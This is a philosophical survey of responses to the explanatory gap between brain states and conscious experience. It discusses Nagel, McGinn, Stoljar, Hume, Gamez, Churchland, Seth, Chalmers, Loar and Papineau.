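Nagel calls his proposal expansionist, in contrast to reductionist proposals that analyse the mind in terms of behaviour or causal roles. He wants a successor to our concept of mind that keeps what we already know about experience but leaves room for discoveries about its nature, as the ordinary concept of water left room for the discovery of its chemical composition. This means accepting that introspection does not tell us everything about the nature of a taste. Nagel hopes that people in the distant future will look at a working brain and understand that this is what tasting chocolate looks like from the outside.

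In 2002 he wrote that the blank would have to be filled by a state, X, whose nature guarantees both that it feels a certain way and that it has a certain physiology. The taste and N would both be X, rather than effects of it, and the ordinary concept of each would give a partial view of X.

Nagel has to say why X would be more than a label, since it is easy to invent a concept that covers two things. The concept of a ham sandwich entails both ham and bread, but bread can exist without ham. By contrast, the pressure and temperature of a gas in a sealed container rise together because the same molecules move faster. Once physicists have explained both rises this way, they cannot conceive of one without the other. They also use the molecules to explain many other things. Nagel expects X to account for both the taste and N by a single activity or structure, and to let scientists derive further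 correlations between brain and experience that nobody has noticed. X should also apply to every conscious species, even those whose experiences we cannot imagine.

Nagel bases one conjecture about the link on patients whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected. Each half seems able to support some consciousness of its own. He infers that an ordinary mind has parts that are both mental and physical. There may be smaller parts, perhaps processes rather than pieces of tissue, each with an essential physical side and a mental side that no human could imagine. Our experiences would then be made up of such parts.

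Nagel calls his own proposal speculation "of the most extravagant kind". For the conjecture to help, someone would have to explain how mental parts make up a mental whole. We understand how small objects make up large ones because both are in space, but Nagel admits that we have no comparable idea of how lesser subjects or fragments of experience could make up a person's experience. A dualist who answers Schaffer by saying that human experience is made up of the simple experiences of particles faces the same problem.

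### McGinn's argument that we cannot have the concept

Nagel has described his position as close to McGinn's but without the pessimism. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, bases that pessimism on what he calls cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property is real.

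A mind that lacks the concepts to solve a problem may still be able to see that the problem exists. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human beings do. The creature might notice that a gas presses harder on its container as it gets hotter, and wonder why. But it can't perceive molecules, so it can't form the concept that would answer its question. Gases would always seem mysterious to it, even though their behavior has an ordinary explanation.

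McGinn thinks we are in this position with regard to our own brains. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, because he finds it implausible that the correlations between the two have no further explanation. He calls this property P and asks how we might form a concept of it.

We can observe our experiences through introspection, but not how they depend on the brain, and McGinn sees no reason to think that closer attention would change this. Nor can we find P by analysing the concepts we apply to our experiences, just as nobody could have discovered how life arises from matter by reflecting on the word "life". He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would explain a bat's experience of echoes, and that to understand this explanation we would need a concept of the experience, which we cannot form because we have never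 had one like it.

McGinn also considers whether studying the brain could reveal the link. He asks readers to think of anything they could perceive in a brain that would let them understand why it is conscious. He expects them to fail because the senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and movements, and spatial arrangements seem to be the wrong kind of thing to account for a taste.

Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, so McGinn also has to rule out inferring P. He thinks the concepts we introduce to explain observations resemble the ones we used to describe them. We arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of objects like the ones we see, only much smaller. Even if scientists can make larger leaps, he argues, they will introduce only what they need to explain their data. They do not need experience to explain the physical data about the brain,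 so they will never have a reason to introduce the property that explains experience.

McGinn draws the comforting conclusion that, if P exists, the link between the brain and experience is in itself no stranger than the link between the liver and bile, and looks like magic only because of our own limitations. He suspects that the link is even rather simple, because experience appeared early in evolution and exists in many animals, whereas language, which he thinks we understand better, came late. He imagines that the manual God consulted when making the animals explains consciousness in an early chapter, well before the difficult ones on mammalian reproduction and speech.

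McGinn is more cautious than Nagel about necessity. P guarantees experience by definition, but we do not know how P is related to the brain properties we can describe, so he thinks we cannot tell whether the link between N and the taste of chocolate is necessary or contingent.

### From "we have not" to "we cannot"

McGinn calls the fact that nobody has solved the problem suggestive but "scarcely conclusive", and he grants that the example of the monkey shows only that we could be closed to P. His conclusion that we are closed to it therefore depends on his arguments about introspection and the brain, and those arguments have several weak points.

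One step in the argument about inference doesn't follow. We don't need the tides to explain why apples fall, but we do need gravity, which also explains the tides. Likewise, neuroscientists might introduce a property to explain purely physical data and later find that it also explains experience. McGinn could answer that no property introduced this way would strike us as explaining experience. But then the argument depends on what we can now imagine finding satisfactory, and people who had never heard of sound waves could not have imagined how a sound might have physical parts.

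McGinn also considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, while Nagel would have scientists use them together. Nagel agrees that physical data alone would never give anyone a reason to introduce X, but he thinks scientists would introduce it to explain the physical and introspective data together, including their correlation. McGinn could reply that scientists might have a reason to believe in a common basis without having a concept of what it is. This is a fair point, and a phrase like "whatever explains both" would not make anything intelligible. But physicists have often started out knowing little more about something than what it had to explain, and learned what it was by working out a theory. McGinn gives no argument that this could not happen here.

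Mathematics is a further difficulty for him. He acknowledges that our mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones might solve the problem easily. He thinks such a mind would be very unlike ours, but he does not explain why it would have to form *all* its concepts this way. Humans already combine mathematical concepts with observations whenever they do physics.

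The bat argument shows at most that we could not fully understand a theory covering every kind of experience. It doesn't apply to experiences we can have, such as the taste of chocolate. Nagel had also proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of experiences to creatures who cannot have them. McGinn objects that such descriptions would not explain how the felt side of experience depends on the brain. He may well be right, but his objection applies only to this method.

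In *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, Stoljar objects more generally that to know we are closed to something, we would have to know both where the limits of human knowledge lie and that the thing lies beyond them. He thinks we know neither. McGinn would say that he has identified a limit in how we form concepts. But his account of concept formation is a sketch, and it would need to be much better established to support a claim about what our species can never do. Closure remains a real possibility, but nobody has shown that it is true.

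### Stoljar's slugs

Stoljar thinks we can answer the arguments against physicalism without appealing to closure. His ignorance hypothesis is that there is a type of non-experiential truth that bears on experience but that we do not know. A non-experiential truth is one that is not itself about what anything is like for a subject. He illustrates the hypothesis with a story that both reviewers of his 2006 book *Ignorance and Imagination* retell.

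Some intelligent slugs live on a mosaic made of two kinds of tile, triangles and pie slices. Some of the pie slices are arranged in circles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles, but not individual pie slices. Their philosophers have good reason to believe that circles are made of something more basic. But the only other things they know about are triangles, and no arrangement of triangles makes a circle, so some slugs wrongly conclude that circles are basic. If they discovered the pie slices, they would see at once how circles fit into their world.

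Stoljar believes that we may be like the slugs when we think about zombies. A slug that imagines a region with all the same triangles and no circles has not imagined a region with all the same tiles. Similarly, a zombie is supposed to be like us in all physical respects. If "all" covers only the physical truths we know about, perhaps we can conceive of a zombie, but this shows only that experience does not follow from those truths. If "all" also covers the physical truths we are ignorant of, we have not really conceived of a zombie, because we do not know what we would have to include.

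In Marshall's interview with him, *epistemic consciousness*, he gives three reasons for accepting the hypothesis: we should never assume that we know everything relevant, our ignorance would explain why we are so puzzled, and other people have been in the same position. His historical cases include Descartes, who lacked the modern notion of computation and argued that no purely physical thing could use language intelligently.

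Some philosophers reply that we know enough about the brain. David Lewis wrote that physicists understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and the brain is ordinary matter. Stoljar answers that we understand some features of the brain, such as how its mass depends on the mass of its parts, but obviously not how experience depends on it. His answer works against anyone who simply asserts that we have all the relevant facts, but it doesn't show that what is missing is a non-experiential truth, as the hypothesis requires.

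Trogdon (2009), reviewing *Ignorance and Imagination*, objects that the slugs are better off than we are. A clever slug could work out that tiles of some undetected shape might make up a circle, so it knows roughly what kind of truth would help, whereas we have no idea how any non-experiential truth could make experience intelligible. Trogdon thinks this matters because our main reason for believing that scientific truths settle all the others is that scientific explanations generally succeed, and here we can't see how one could. Stoljar holds that a truth can follow from others even if we don't find the connection intelligible, and he is right to separate the two. But as Trogdon points out, the slug example doesn't capture our ignorance of what kind of truth would help. Nagel's example of sound, in which people did not even know what it would mean for a sound to have parts, comes closer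 to our situation.

The review of Stoljar's *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar worry. Stoljar wants to avoid McGinn's claim that our ignorance is incurable, and suggests it may be of an ordinary kind, like Descartes's. The worry is that the more ordinary the missing truths are, the harder it is to see how learning them could make zombies inconceivable. Stoljar gives an example of how a truth about experience can follow from one that is not about experience: if John is a number, then John is not in pain. Anyone who understands both claims can see that the second follows from the first, even though a person could understand the first without having the concept of pain. The reviewer grants this but does not find it helpful, since we want to understand how a physical truth could guarantee that someone *is* in pain.

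### What the concept would be of

Nagel thinks that people may some day acquire the missing concept, McGinn thinks that they never will, and Stoljar thinks that we cannot tell. They also disagree about what it would be a concept of, and objections to one of them do not always apply to the others.

Stoljar's missing truths are non-experiential. He is willing to call them physical in a loose sense, and they need not be of a very unfamiliar kind. McGinn's P is a natural property of the brain, but could not be a matter of how things are arranged in space. Nagel's X is neither mental nor physical in the present sense, and any description of it would already imply that it is like something for a subject. So if Nagel is right, what we lack is not a non-experiential truth, and the ignorance hypothesis as Stoljar states it does not describe our situation. The complaint that no non-experiential truth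 could ever explain experience does not apply to X, but Nagel has to say how one state could have both a mental and a physical side without merely joining them, as a ham sandwich joins ham and bread.

A recent view related to Nagel's would require a larger revision. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* suggests that the trouble may lie in the assumption, shared by physicalists and dualists, that reality consists of a single objective world. For example, when Christian List, one of the paper's two authors, looks at a beige computer screen, it is true for everyone that List is seeing the screen, but "I am seeing a beige screen" is true only from his perspective. The paper explores the view that there are irreducibly first-personal facts of this sort, and that adding new properties to the objective world, as Chalmers does, would leave them out. Like Nagel,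 DeBrota and List think that our picture of the world may need to change to make room for subjects. But accepting first-personal facts would not explain why N goes with the taste of chocolate, and neither does accepting experience as basic.

### A concept that nobody can describe

One could reasonably object that none of this explains anything. Stoljar illustrates the objection with a story about Bill, who announces a theory of some puzzling phenomenon and then tells his audience that he has no idea what explains it. Nagel's X seems little better than Bill's theory, since Nagel says what X would have to do but not what it is.

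Nagel concedes most of this. He says that describing a theory's logical features is not the same as producing it, and that producing it would require far more data than anyone has. But he thinks nobody can look for such a theory without at least a partial idea of what it would be like, and his requirements rule out some proposals. John Searle, for example, holds that mental states are higher-level physical states of the brain caused by lower-level processes. Nagel replies that this does not explain why the cause and the effect could not exist without each other. He also points out that all the great reductions in science relied on concepts that somebody had to invent and that people accepted because of what they could explain with them.

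This is a good defence of the search, but it gives no reason to believe that there is anything to find. In 1998 Nagel wrote that we should not believe mental events are physical events unless we can understand how they could be. Yet he believes in a necessary connection that, by his own account, nobody understands. He could appeal to the caterpillar in the safe, where there is good evidence but no explanation. But the owner of the safe has ruled out the other obvious possibility, that someone swapped the caterpillar for a butterfly, while Nagel has not ruled out that the mental and the physical are connected by a contingent law.

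McGinn requires less of the missing concept. He accepts that we will never have the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, and claims only that knowing there is one should stop us feeling that nature contains miracles. This will reassure those who already agree with him that the correlations between brain states and experience must have an explanation.

Stoljar thinks that the comparison with Bill confuses two questions. One is what explains experience, which he agrees he has not answered. The other is whether the arguments about zombies and Mary show that no set of physical facts could necessitate experience. His answer is that they do not if we are ignorant of some of the relevant facts, because they assume that we know them all. Such ignorance would stop the zombie argument from establishing dualism, but it would not show that dualism is false, and it would also make it harder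 to be confident that physicalism is true. Stoljar has a separate reason for favouring a view close to physicalism. He thinks that experience is plainly integrated into the rest of nature, and that it is hard to see how it could be if it were basic.

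## The view that finding the regularities is all there is to do

Nagel and McGinn believe something must explain why brain state N goes with the taste of chocolate. People who hold the regularity view think perhaps nothing does. Every explanation stops somewhere, and if this one stops at a law, someone who knows the law is no worse off than a physicist who knows the basic laws of physics but can't say why they hold. David Hume went further and argued that we can't say why any cause has the effect it does.

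### Hume on matter and thought

In *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume responds to an argument that many philosophers had used to prove that matter cannot cause thought. They argued that dividing a body only produces smaller bodies, and moving it only produces motion. They thought it would be absurd if moving in a circle were only motion while moving in an ellipse were also a moral reflection, or if two round particles produced pain by colliding and two triangular ones produced pleasure. Since matter can't change in any other way, they concluded that it can never produce a thought. Chalmers starts from much the same observation when he argues that structure and dynamics explain only more structure and dynamics.

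Hume agreed that thought and motion are very different. He even believed that tastes and passions have no location. We suppose that the taste of a fig is in the fig, but Hume argued that it can't be in only one part, because every part tastes the same, and it can't be spread through the whole fig, because then it would have a shape, which makes no sense for a taste. So he would have agreed with McGinn that a taste is nothing like an arrangement of things in space. But he denied that we can infer from this what can or can't cause a taste.

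Hume argued that we never perceive what connects a cause with its effect. Suppose two one-pound weights hang from a lever at different distances from the pivot. The end with the more distant weight sinks, but Hume thought that nobody could have discovered this by examining the weights. We know it because we have seen such things happen. If a position of bodies can't produce thought because it is only a position of bodies, then for the same reason it can't produce motion, which is plainly false.

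Hume argues that his opponents must choose between two views of causation. If they insist that a cause must have a connection with its effect that the mind can perceive, they must conclude that nothing causes anything, not even God. Saying that an all-powerful being's wishes always come true only repeats what "all-powerful" means. If they instead accept that causes and effects are simply things we find constantly conjoined, then matter does cause thought, because we all notice that changes in our bodies change what we think and feel.

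This is a good answer to the claim that matter *cannot* cause thought. It may not deal with the explanatory gap, though, because the lever may not be a fair comparison. A physicist can derive what the lever will do from general laws of mechanics, which also cover pendulums and planets, but nobody can derive the taste of chocolate from those laws. Hume could reply that the laws of mechanics are only regularities too, so the physicist has just moved the unexplained connection to a deeper level. That seems right, but then we should compare laws about experience with the deepest laws of physics, not with facts about levers. Someone who relies on Hume therefore has to hold that some laws about experience are as basic as those of physics.

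### Ultimate facts of nature

Huxley seems to have thought something like this. His famous 1866 remark, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compares the way consciousness results from irritating nervous tissue to the djinn appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. This makes consciousness seem like magic, with no place in a physiology textbook. In the 1881 printing of his *Lessons in Elementary Physiology*, Huxley instead calls it "just as unaccountable as any other ultimate fact of nature", which suggests that physiologists can record it and carry on.

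The sentence comes just after a description of reflexes. Huxley follows a disturbance along a sensory nerve to the central nervous system, then out along a motor nerve to a muscle, which contracts. All this can happen without our knowing, but often we also have a feeling, and he calls that feeling unaccountable. He doesn't argue for this. In his preface, he says he has tried to keep what all physiologists accept and leave out what is doubtful, so he presumably thought his readers would agree. But a fact we can't account for may not be ultimate, and Huxley gives no reason to think that this one is.

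The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related suggestion in a 2007 review of a book by Galen Strawson. Strawson had argued that experience could not emerge from matter unless something about matter made its emergence intelligible. Fodor replied, only as a possibility, that some basic laws might be laws of emergence rather than laws of physics. These would say that experience appears when matter is organised in certain ways, and there would be no answer to why it does. Schaffer's objection applies more strongly to this suggestion than to Chalmers's proposal, since laws of emergence would presumably have to refer to something as complicated as a brain.

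In *The Philosophy and Science of Consciousness*, Gamez develops the comparison with physics more fully. He observes that we usually find an explanation satisfying when we can picture the steps between one event and another. For example, we can picture how smoking leads to cancer because we know smoke damages DNA and cells with damaged DNA may multiply out of control. Chemists can break these steps into smaller ones, and physicists can break those down further. But eventually they reach the behaviour of elementary particles, or perhaps superstrings, which they can describe but not explain. Gamez expects consciousness researchers to reach a similar point, where they have to accept without further explanation that a certain pattern of brain activity goes with the experience of red. He thinks "genuine brute regularities are not problems at all", because a problem is something we solve by appealing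 to such regularities.

Gamez also has an explanation of why this regularity looks like a problem when others do not. He thinks philosophers picture a grey brain and something red, then try to imagine how the brain could produce the red. On his view, the grey belongs to our experience of a brain, while the brain itself is colourless and nobody can picture it as it really is. The philosophers are therefore comparing two experiences, and they find it hard to get from one to the other only because they have never had the two together. Gamez describes someone who watches a display of his own brain activity while an ice cube is placed in his left hand. Once he has memorised the pattern on the screen, seeing it again makes him think of the cold. Richard Rorty imagined a whole society like this, the Antipodeans, who had developed neurology before any other science. When a child went near a hot stove,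 its mother would cry out that the child was going to stimulate its C-fibres.

People who grew up this way would plausibly find the link between brains and experiences less strange than we do. But they would have got used to it without thereby understanding it, just as people got used to falling bodies long before Newton. The point about pictures does work against McGinn, who asks how colourful experience can arise from "soggy grey matter" and invites his readers to look for an answer in what they could perceive. But it doesn't affect Levine or Chalmers, who ask what we could derive from a physical description of the brain, whether or not anyone can picture what it describes.

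Gamez can concede this, because he doesn't think familiarity would close the gap. He expects a gap to remain however much data we collect, but he denies that it would delay the science. He doesn't know what brute regularities researchers will end up with. They might be simple, connecting "atoms" of experience with some new physical property, or complicated, connecting whole experiences with activity across the brain.

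The regularity view is most persuasive as a reply to someone who has the complete list and still asks why N goes with the taste of chocolate. Gamez would point her to a more general law from which that entry follows. If she asks why the law holds, he can ask what sort of answer she would accept. She could ask the same question about any deeper law, and physicists can't prove that their own basic laws had to be true. So she has to say why she expects more from this law than from theirs. Levine thought it would be odd to find a brute fact at the level of minds, which is a reason to doubt that a law about brains is really basic. But if the law is basic, his suspicion is no reason to think that it still needs explaining.

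### Churchland on arguing from ignorance

Some people who would leave consciousness to the scientists expect them to find more than a list of laws that nobody can explain. They think the puzzle will fade as we learn more about the brain. The philosopher Patricia Churchland stops short of predicting this, but she thinks it is much too early to rule it out.

Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, asks what evidence there is that we could explain attention, memory, planning and the rest and still not understand consciousness. The usual answer is that we can imagine a zombie, but she thinks this tells us only about the people who imagine it. Following Francis Crick, she compares them to someone who claims to imagine a gas that stays cold although its molecules are moving very fast. Nobody would take that as evidence that temperature isn't molecular motion.

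She also complains that the division into easy and hard problems prejudges questions that researchers are still working on. People who are wide awake can be unaware of something until they turn their attention to it, so some scientists suspect that attention is crucial to consciousness. Churchland wants facts, not a definition, to settle whether they are right. She thinks it is unclear, too, what the Hard Problem covers. Everyone agrees that there is something it is like to have a brick land on your bare foot, but people disagree about whether there is something it is like to know where your arms and legs are. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that we can know this without any special feeling. Churchland thinks that clenched fingers feel different from unclenched ones, but she is less sure about eye movements, and she says some of her thoughts just come out of her mouth as she talks.

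Churchland mainly objects that philosophers use their ignorance as a premise. They argue that because nobody understands consciousness, nobody ever could, or that neurons can't explain it. She describes hearing a strange rapping in the woods at night. She doesn't know what caused it, but she can't conclude that it was something from another world, since it may well have been a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin.

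It doesn't help to add that we can't even imagine an explanation. Someone may say she can imagine how the brain turns sensation into movement but not how it produces experience. Yet she may be imagining only that sensory neurons affect interneurons, which in turn affect motor neurons. That is hardly an explanation, but if it counts as one, Churchland says, we can just as easily imagine that the interneurons produce consciousness.

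Churchland gives some good examples of how badly people judge which problems are hard. Mercury's orbit gradually swings around the Sun in a way that astronomers could not explain. They thought this was a minor problem that more data would clear up, but it took Einstein's physics to explain it. Finding out what stars are made of looked nearly hopeless, because nobody could fetch a sample. Then scientists discovered that each element gives off its own pattern of light when heated. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to work out how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass on traits. The structure of DNA supplied the basic answer about inheritance, and protein folding was still unsolved when Churchland wrote.

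Churchland thinks some of the so-called easy problems may turn out to be like Mercury's orbit. For example, a person's signature is recognisably hers whether she writes it with either hand, her foot or her mouth, even though she uses different muscles each time and may never have practised with most of them. Churchland points out that nobody understood how the nervous system represents the signature, and that neuroscientists lacked important ideas, not just details.

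All this is a reason to distrust anyone's ranking of problems, including an optimistic one. Mercury's orbit seemed to be an ordinary problem but required a revolution in physics, so consciousness may require one too. Churchland accepts this, and says she can't tell whether consciousness or the control of movement will need a radical solution. Her argument therefore counts most against McGinn, who claims to know that we will never solve the problem. It counts little against Nagel, who thinks we need a concept nobody has yet formed, and Stoljar could welcome it, since he also accuses philosophers of overlooking what they don't know. But it doesn't support the claim that a complete set of regularities would leave nothing to explain. Churchland doesn't need that claim, because she advises doing the science first and seeing what happens.

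### Seth's real problem

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that researchers work on what he calls the "real problem" of consciousness, which is to explain the particular properties of our experiences in terms of mechanisms in the brain and body. *The Real Problem*, a review of Seth's book *Being You*, presents his standard of success as explaining, predicting and controlling these properties. On this approach, researchers begin by asking, for example, why a strawberry looks red or why your hand feels like part of you, rather than why there is any experience at all.

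A strawberry looks red in both warm and bluish light, although the light reaching the eye is quite different. In one picture of strawberries, the fruit looks red although the pixels are grey. On Seth's account, the brain guesses what kind of surface would produce the signals it is receiving under the current lighting, and the redness we see is part of that guess. This explains why the colour hardly changes when the light does, and it lets us predict that people can see red where there is no red light.

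The rubber-hand illusion shows what it means to control an experience. If someone strokes a rubber hand in front of you with a brush while stroking your real hand in the same way, you start to feel that the rubber hand is yours, and you flinch when someone threatens it. Seth argues that the brain uses the match between what you see and what you feel to work out what belongs to your body. Something similar can happen with the whole body. In 2007, researchers gave people headsets that showed live video of themselves from a few feet behind. When they felt a brush and saw it stroking the figure in front of them at the same moment, they reported that the figure was their own body and that they were watching it from outside.

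The reviewer thinks the mystery of consciousness will disappear as the mystery of life did, when biologists explained one aspect of living things after another. The experiments can't establish this. They show that researchers can find out what affects people's experiences and sometimes change an experience at will. Gamez could accept all these results and still expect to reach a regularity that nobody can explain.

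Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth describe the field's aims in *Consciousness science* (2025). They want a precise theory that accounts for all the properties of consciousness, both what it does and what it is like. They would also like a test for consciousness in beings such as infants, patients, other animals and AI systems. They report that researchers are gradually moving from looking for neural correlates to testing theories, and recommend paying more attention to the character of experience itself. They list the philosophical puzzles about how experience relates to the brain as obstacles, but give equal space to practical ones, such as getting reliable and complete data about something private.

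They also describe a field in some disorder. One review counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Another found that only 35 per cent of the relevant experiments were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, only 7 per cent tested more than one theory, and only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory. Cleeremans and colleagues think too many researchers are trying to confirm theories and too few are trying to refute or compare them. This fits Churchland's view that, with so much ordinary work left to do, nobody can be confident about how puzzling consciousness will seem once that work is done.

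### The mapping problem

Researchers who disagree about the nature of consciousness can still work together on what David Bourget calls the mapping problem, which is to find out which features of a system go with which experiences. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Shamil Chandaria, Seth and their colleagues argue that people with most philosophical views can join in, not only physicalists and panpsychists. A dualist like Chalmers can treat the answer as a statement of the psychophysical laws. Even an illusionist, who denies that there is anything to experience beyond the functions, wants to know which mechanisms give us the impression that there is.

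They all have to assume that a system's organisation determines its experience, or at least lets us predict it reliably, and that we can discover how. "Organisation" here includes a system's behaviour, computations, causal structure, physical make-up and surroundings, so the assumption is much weaker than Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Someone who thinks that Chalmers's silicon Robot has no experience can accept it, because she can say that what a brain is made of is one of the things that matter. If the assumption is false, two systems might be alike in every way we can examine although only one of them is conscious, and no amount of research would tell us which.

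Chandaria and colleagues adopt the assumption as a condition of doing the research, without trying to prove it. They set aside views that conflict with it, but don't claim that those views are false. One is a dualism with no laws connecting mind and body. Another is the view that whether a thing is a subject of experience is a brute fact, independent of how the thing is organised.

Two of their other exclusions are less convincing. They leave out views like McGinn's, on which the link between brain and experience is real but we can't understand it. But McGinn thinks we can't understand what explains the correlations, and he never says we can't find out what they are. He could help complete the list of correlations and still hold that nobody would ever understand them. They also leave out epiphenomenalism, because experiences that have no effects would leave no evidence of the mapping. This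 is a serious worry about how we could test a proposed mapping, but an epiphenomenalist can still believe in laws that tie every experience strictly to a brain state, as Chalmers does in the version of his view on which experience has no effects. On that version there is a mapping, and the doubt is only about whether we could know it.

Chandaria and colleagues only set aside the question of why there is any experience at all, while people who hold the regularity view think it has no further answer.

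### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered Churchland in 1997. Like Levine, he thinks heat is a poor comparison with consciousness because, apart from the feeling of warmth, scientists only had to explain what heat does, and the facts about molecules guarantee all of that. If we really imagine the molecules moving as they do in a hot gas, we have already imagined a gas that does what hot gases do. Physicists could leave the feeling of warmth for a later theory of consciousness, but people working on that theory can't leave it for another one.

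Churchland's evidence about attention doesn't settle the matter either. Chalmers answers a similar point of Dennett's with a comparison borrowed from Gregg Rosenberg. Perhaps little of a colour would be left if we took away its hue, but that wouldn't show that a colour is only its hue, since it also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, even if we lose all awareness of a thing when we stop attending to it, awareness might involve more than attention.

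Chalmers can also deny that he is arguing from our present ignorance. He supposes that scientists have explained all the brain's functions, and claims that they would still not have explained why performing them comes with experience. This is a fair reply to the story about the raccoon. But Churchland can ask how he knows what the scientists would understand by then, since he can suppose that neuroscience is complete without knowing what it would contain. Chalmers reports that most people in audiences he has informally polled thought that something beyond the functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. These polls show that Dennett's view is unusual, but they won't persuade Churchland, who thinks that people's convictions about unsolved problems are a poor guide to them.

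Chalmers wrote this long before *Being You*, but the same reply applies to Seth. If neuroscientists learned exactly how the brain guesses the colours of surfaces, they could explain why a strawberry looks red rather than grey in bluish light. Someone could still ask why any experience accompanies the guessing, and a better account of the guessing doesn't seem to be the right kind of answer. Seth may hope that people will eventually stop asking. That would count in his favour if they had come to see that there was nothing left to explain, but not if they had just become used to the question, like the Antipodeans.

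Hume and Gamez's view doesn't require anyone to stop asking why physical processes come with experience. They can agree with Chalmers that science doesn't answer this question, since they think science doesn't explain why any basic law holds. Chalmers can't easily object, because his own basic laws wouldn't answer it either. He and Gamez want much the same research and expect it to end in much the same way. The main difference is that Chalmers thinks we can already tell by argument that experience is a basic feature of the world, whereas Gamez would rather suspend judgement on the metaphysics and find out where the brute regularities are.

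## The view that the concepts we already have create the problem

Chalmers's laws would connect two things, brain state N and the taste of chocolate. Many physicalists think these are one thing that we can think about in two ways. If they are right, someone with the complete list of brain states and experiences isn't missing any data or concept, and the link puzzles her only because of how human beings think about experience.

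The best-known version of this view is the phenomenal-concept strategy, which Stoljar named. Its defenders accept that nobody could derive the taste of chocolate a priori from the physical truths, and that zombies are conceivable. They attribute this to our phenomenal concepts, like the one Mary acquires when she sees red, which have no a priori connection with our concepts of neurons. They also hope to explain in physical terms why we have such concepts, which would give them a physical explanation of the explanatory gap, though not of experience. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, but argues that it cannot succeed.

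### Water, alcohol and the experience of red

Physicalists usually begin with the example of water. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but water could not have existed without H2O, because they are the same stuff. Philosophers call this an a posteriori identity, meaning one that is necessary but known only by observation. If brain state N is the taste of chocolate in the same way, N could not occur without the taste, even if we can easily imagine that it does.

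But experience seems to differ from water, and Brian Loar tried to address the difference in a 1990 paper that became the classic statement of the strategy. Polcyn (2007) explains in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* that Loar considers someone who knows that a bottle contains CH3CH2OH but not that it contains alcohol. We think of alcohol as whatever makes beer and wine intoxicating, and it is a contingent fact that this molecule does so. When she learns that the bottle contains alcohol, she learns a new property of a substance she already knew about.

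We can't easily say the same about Mary when she leaves her black-and-white room. If she learns a new property of a brain state she has already read about, that property would have to be how the state feels, since this is how she now thinks of it. But how an experience feels is not a contingent sign of it, as intoxication is of alcohol, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So the feeling itself is what the physicalist wants to identify with something physical, and Mary already knew everything physical.

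Loar thinks this looks like a problem only because philosophers assume that an identity can't be a discovery unless one of the two concepts picks out its object by a contingent property. He calls this assumption the semantic premise and rejects it. He argues that two concepts can be independent simply because we use them differently. Some concepts are recognitional, which means we apply them by recognising something as "one of those" without any theory about it. A person can recognise a cramp by how it feels without knowing that it is a muscle contracting. Loar thinks phenomenal concepts are recognitional too, whereas the concept of N belongs to a theory about neurons. Nothing in the way we use either concept leads to the other, so we can't reason from neurons to the taste, even if both concepts refer to the same state.

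Polcyn replies that this doesn't help us understand how the two could be the same. If each concept shows us what its object essentially is, it is hard to see how both could show us the same thing without our being able to tell. Loar's examples don't help, because we pick out a cramp by a feeling that the muscle contraction might not have caused. Chalmers argues that other recognitional concepts can share an object with a theoretical concept only because they pick it out by a contingent property of this kind. Loar can answer that experience is the exception, and he may be right, but then he can't use water or alcohol to show that such an identity is possible. Those examples show only that some identities are both necessary and discovered by observation.

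### Papineau on identities

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, agrees that we can't derive truths about experience from physical truths, but denies that this is what makes the link between them puzzling. He asks what more a derivation would let us explain, since the identity of experiences with physical states, like any identity, needs no explanation. For example, we can ask why Samuel Clemens was also called Mark Twain, but not why Clemens and Twain were the same person.

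We can also have evidence for an identity without a derivation. Suppose we found that people are in pain when their C-fibres fire, that injury causes both the pain and the firing, and that people then avoid whatever injured them. This would support the claim that pain is C-fibre firing, even if our concept of pain included nothing about injury or avoidance. Once we accepted the identity, we could explain why injury causes pain by explaining why it makes C-fibres fire. Papineau concludes that if people could really bring themselves to believe such identities, they would find nothing left to explain.

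He thinks hardly anyone believes them, including people who call themselves physicalists. They say that the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, a phrase McLaughlin warns against, although nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. They also feel, at least at first, that zombies are possible. Someone who believes that Cicero was Tully can't make sense of Cicero existing without Tully, and a physicalist who fully believed that pain is C-fibre firing should find the firing without the pain just as absurd.

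One of Papineau's explanations compares phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about experiences, to quotation marks. On this account, we think of an experience with a thought of the form "that state: …", and the experience itself fills the blank. Suppose someone considers the claim that seeing red is a certain activity in V4, part of the visual cortex. When she thinks of seeing red, she may see or imagine something red, but nothing like this happens when she thinks of V4. The description of V4 may then seem to her to leave the experience out. This would be a mistake, since a description can refer to an experience without producing it, just as the word "chocolate" refers to chocolate without tasting of it. Papineau calls the mistake the "antipathetic fallacy". His account resembles Nagel's, on which we imagine brain states perceptually and experiences sympathetically, but Papineau doesn't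 think we need a new concept to see past the illusion.

Pär Sundström objects that we should then also resist the claim that seeing red is John's most noticeable experience at the moment. Here too, only one half of the claim would make us imagine red, yet nobody feels that seeing red must be something different. Papineau answers that we may imagine red for both halves, and would like psychologists to investigate. He also considers the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that infants are born with separate systems for understanding minds and objects. But that suggestion implies that we would be dualists about all mental states, and Papineau thinks we aren't at all inclined to be dualists about, say, someone's belief that Jack stole the tarts when she isn't thinking about it. So he has no settled explanation of why dualism comes so naturally to us. He expects the feeling to persist even in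 people who know better, just as we still feel that the ground is at rest although we know the Earth moves.

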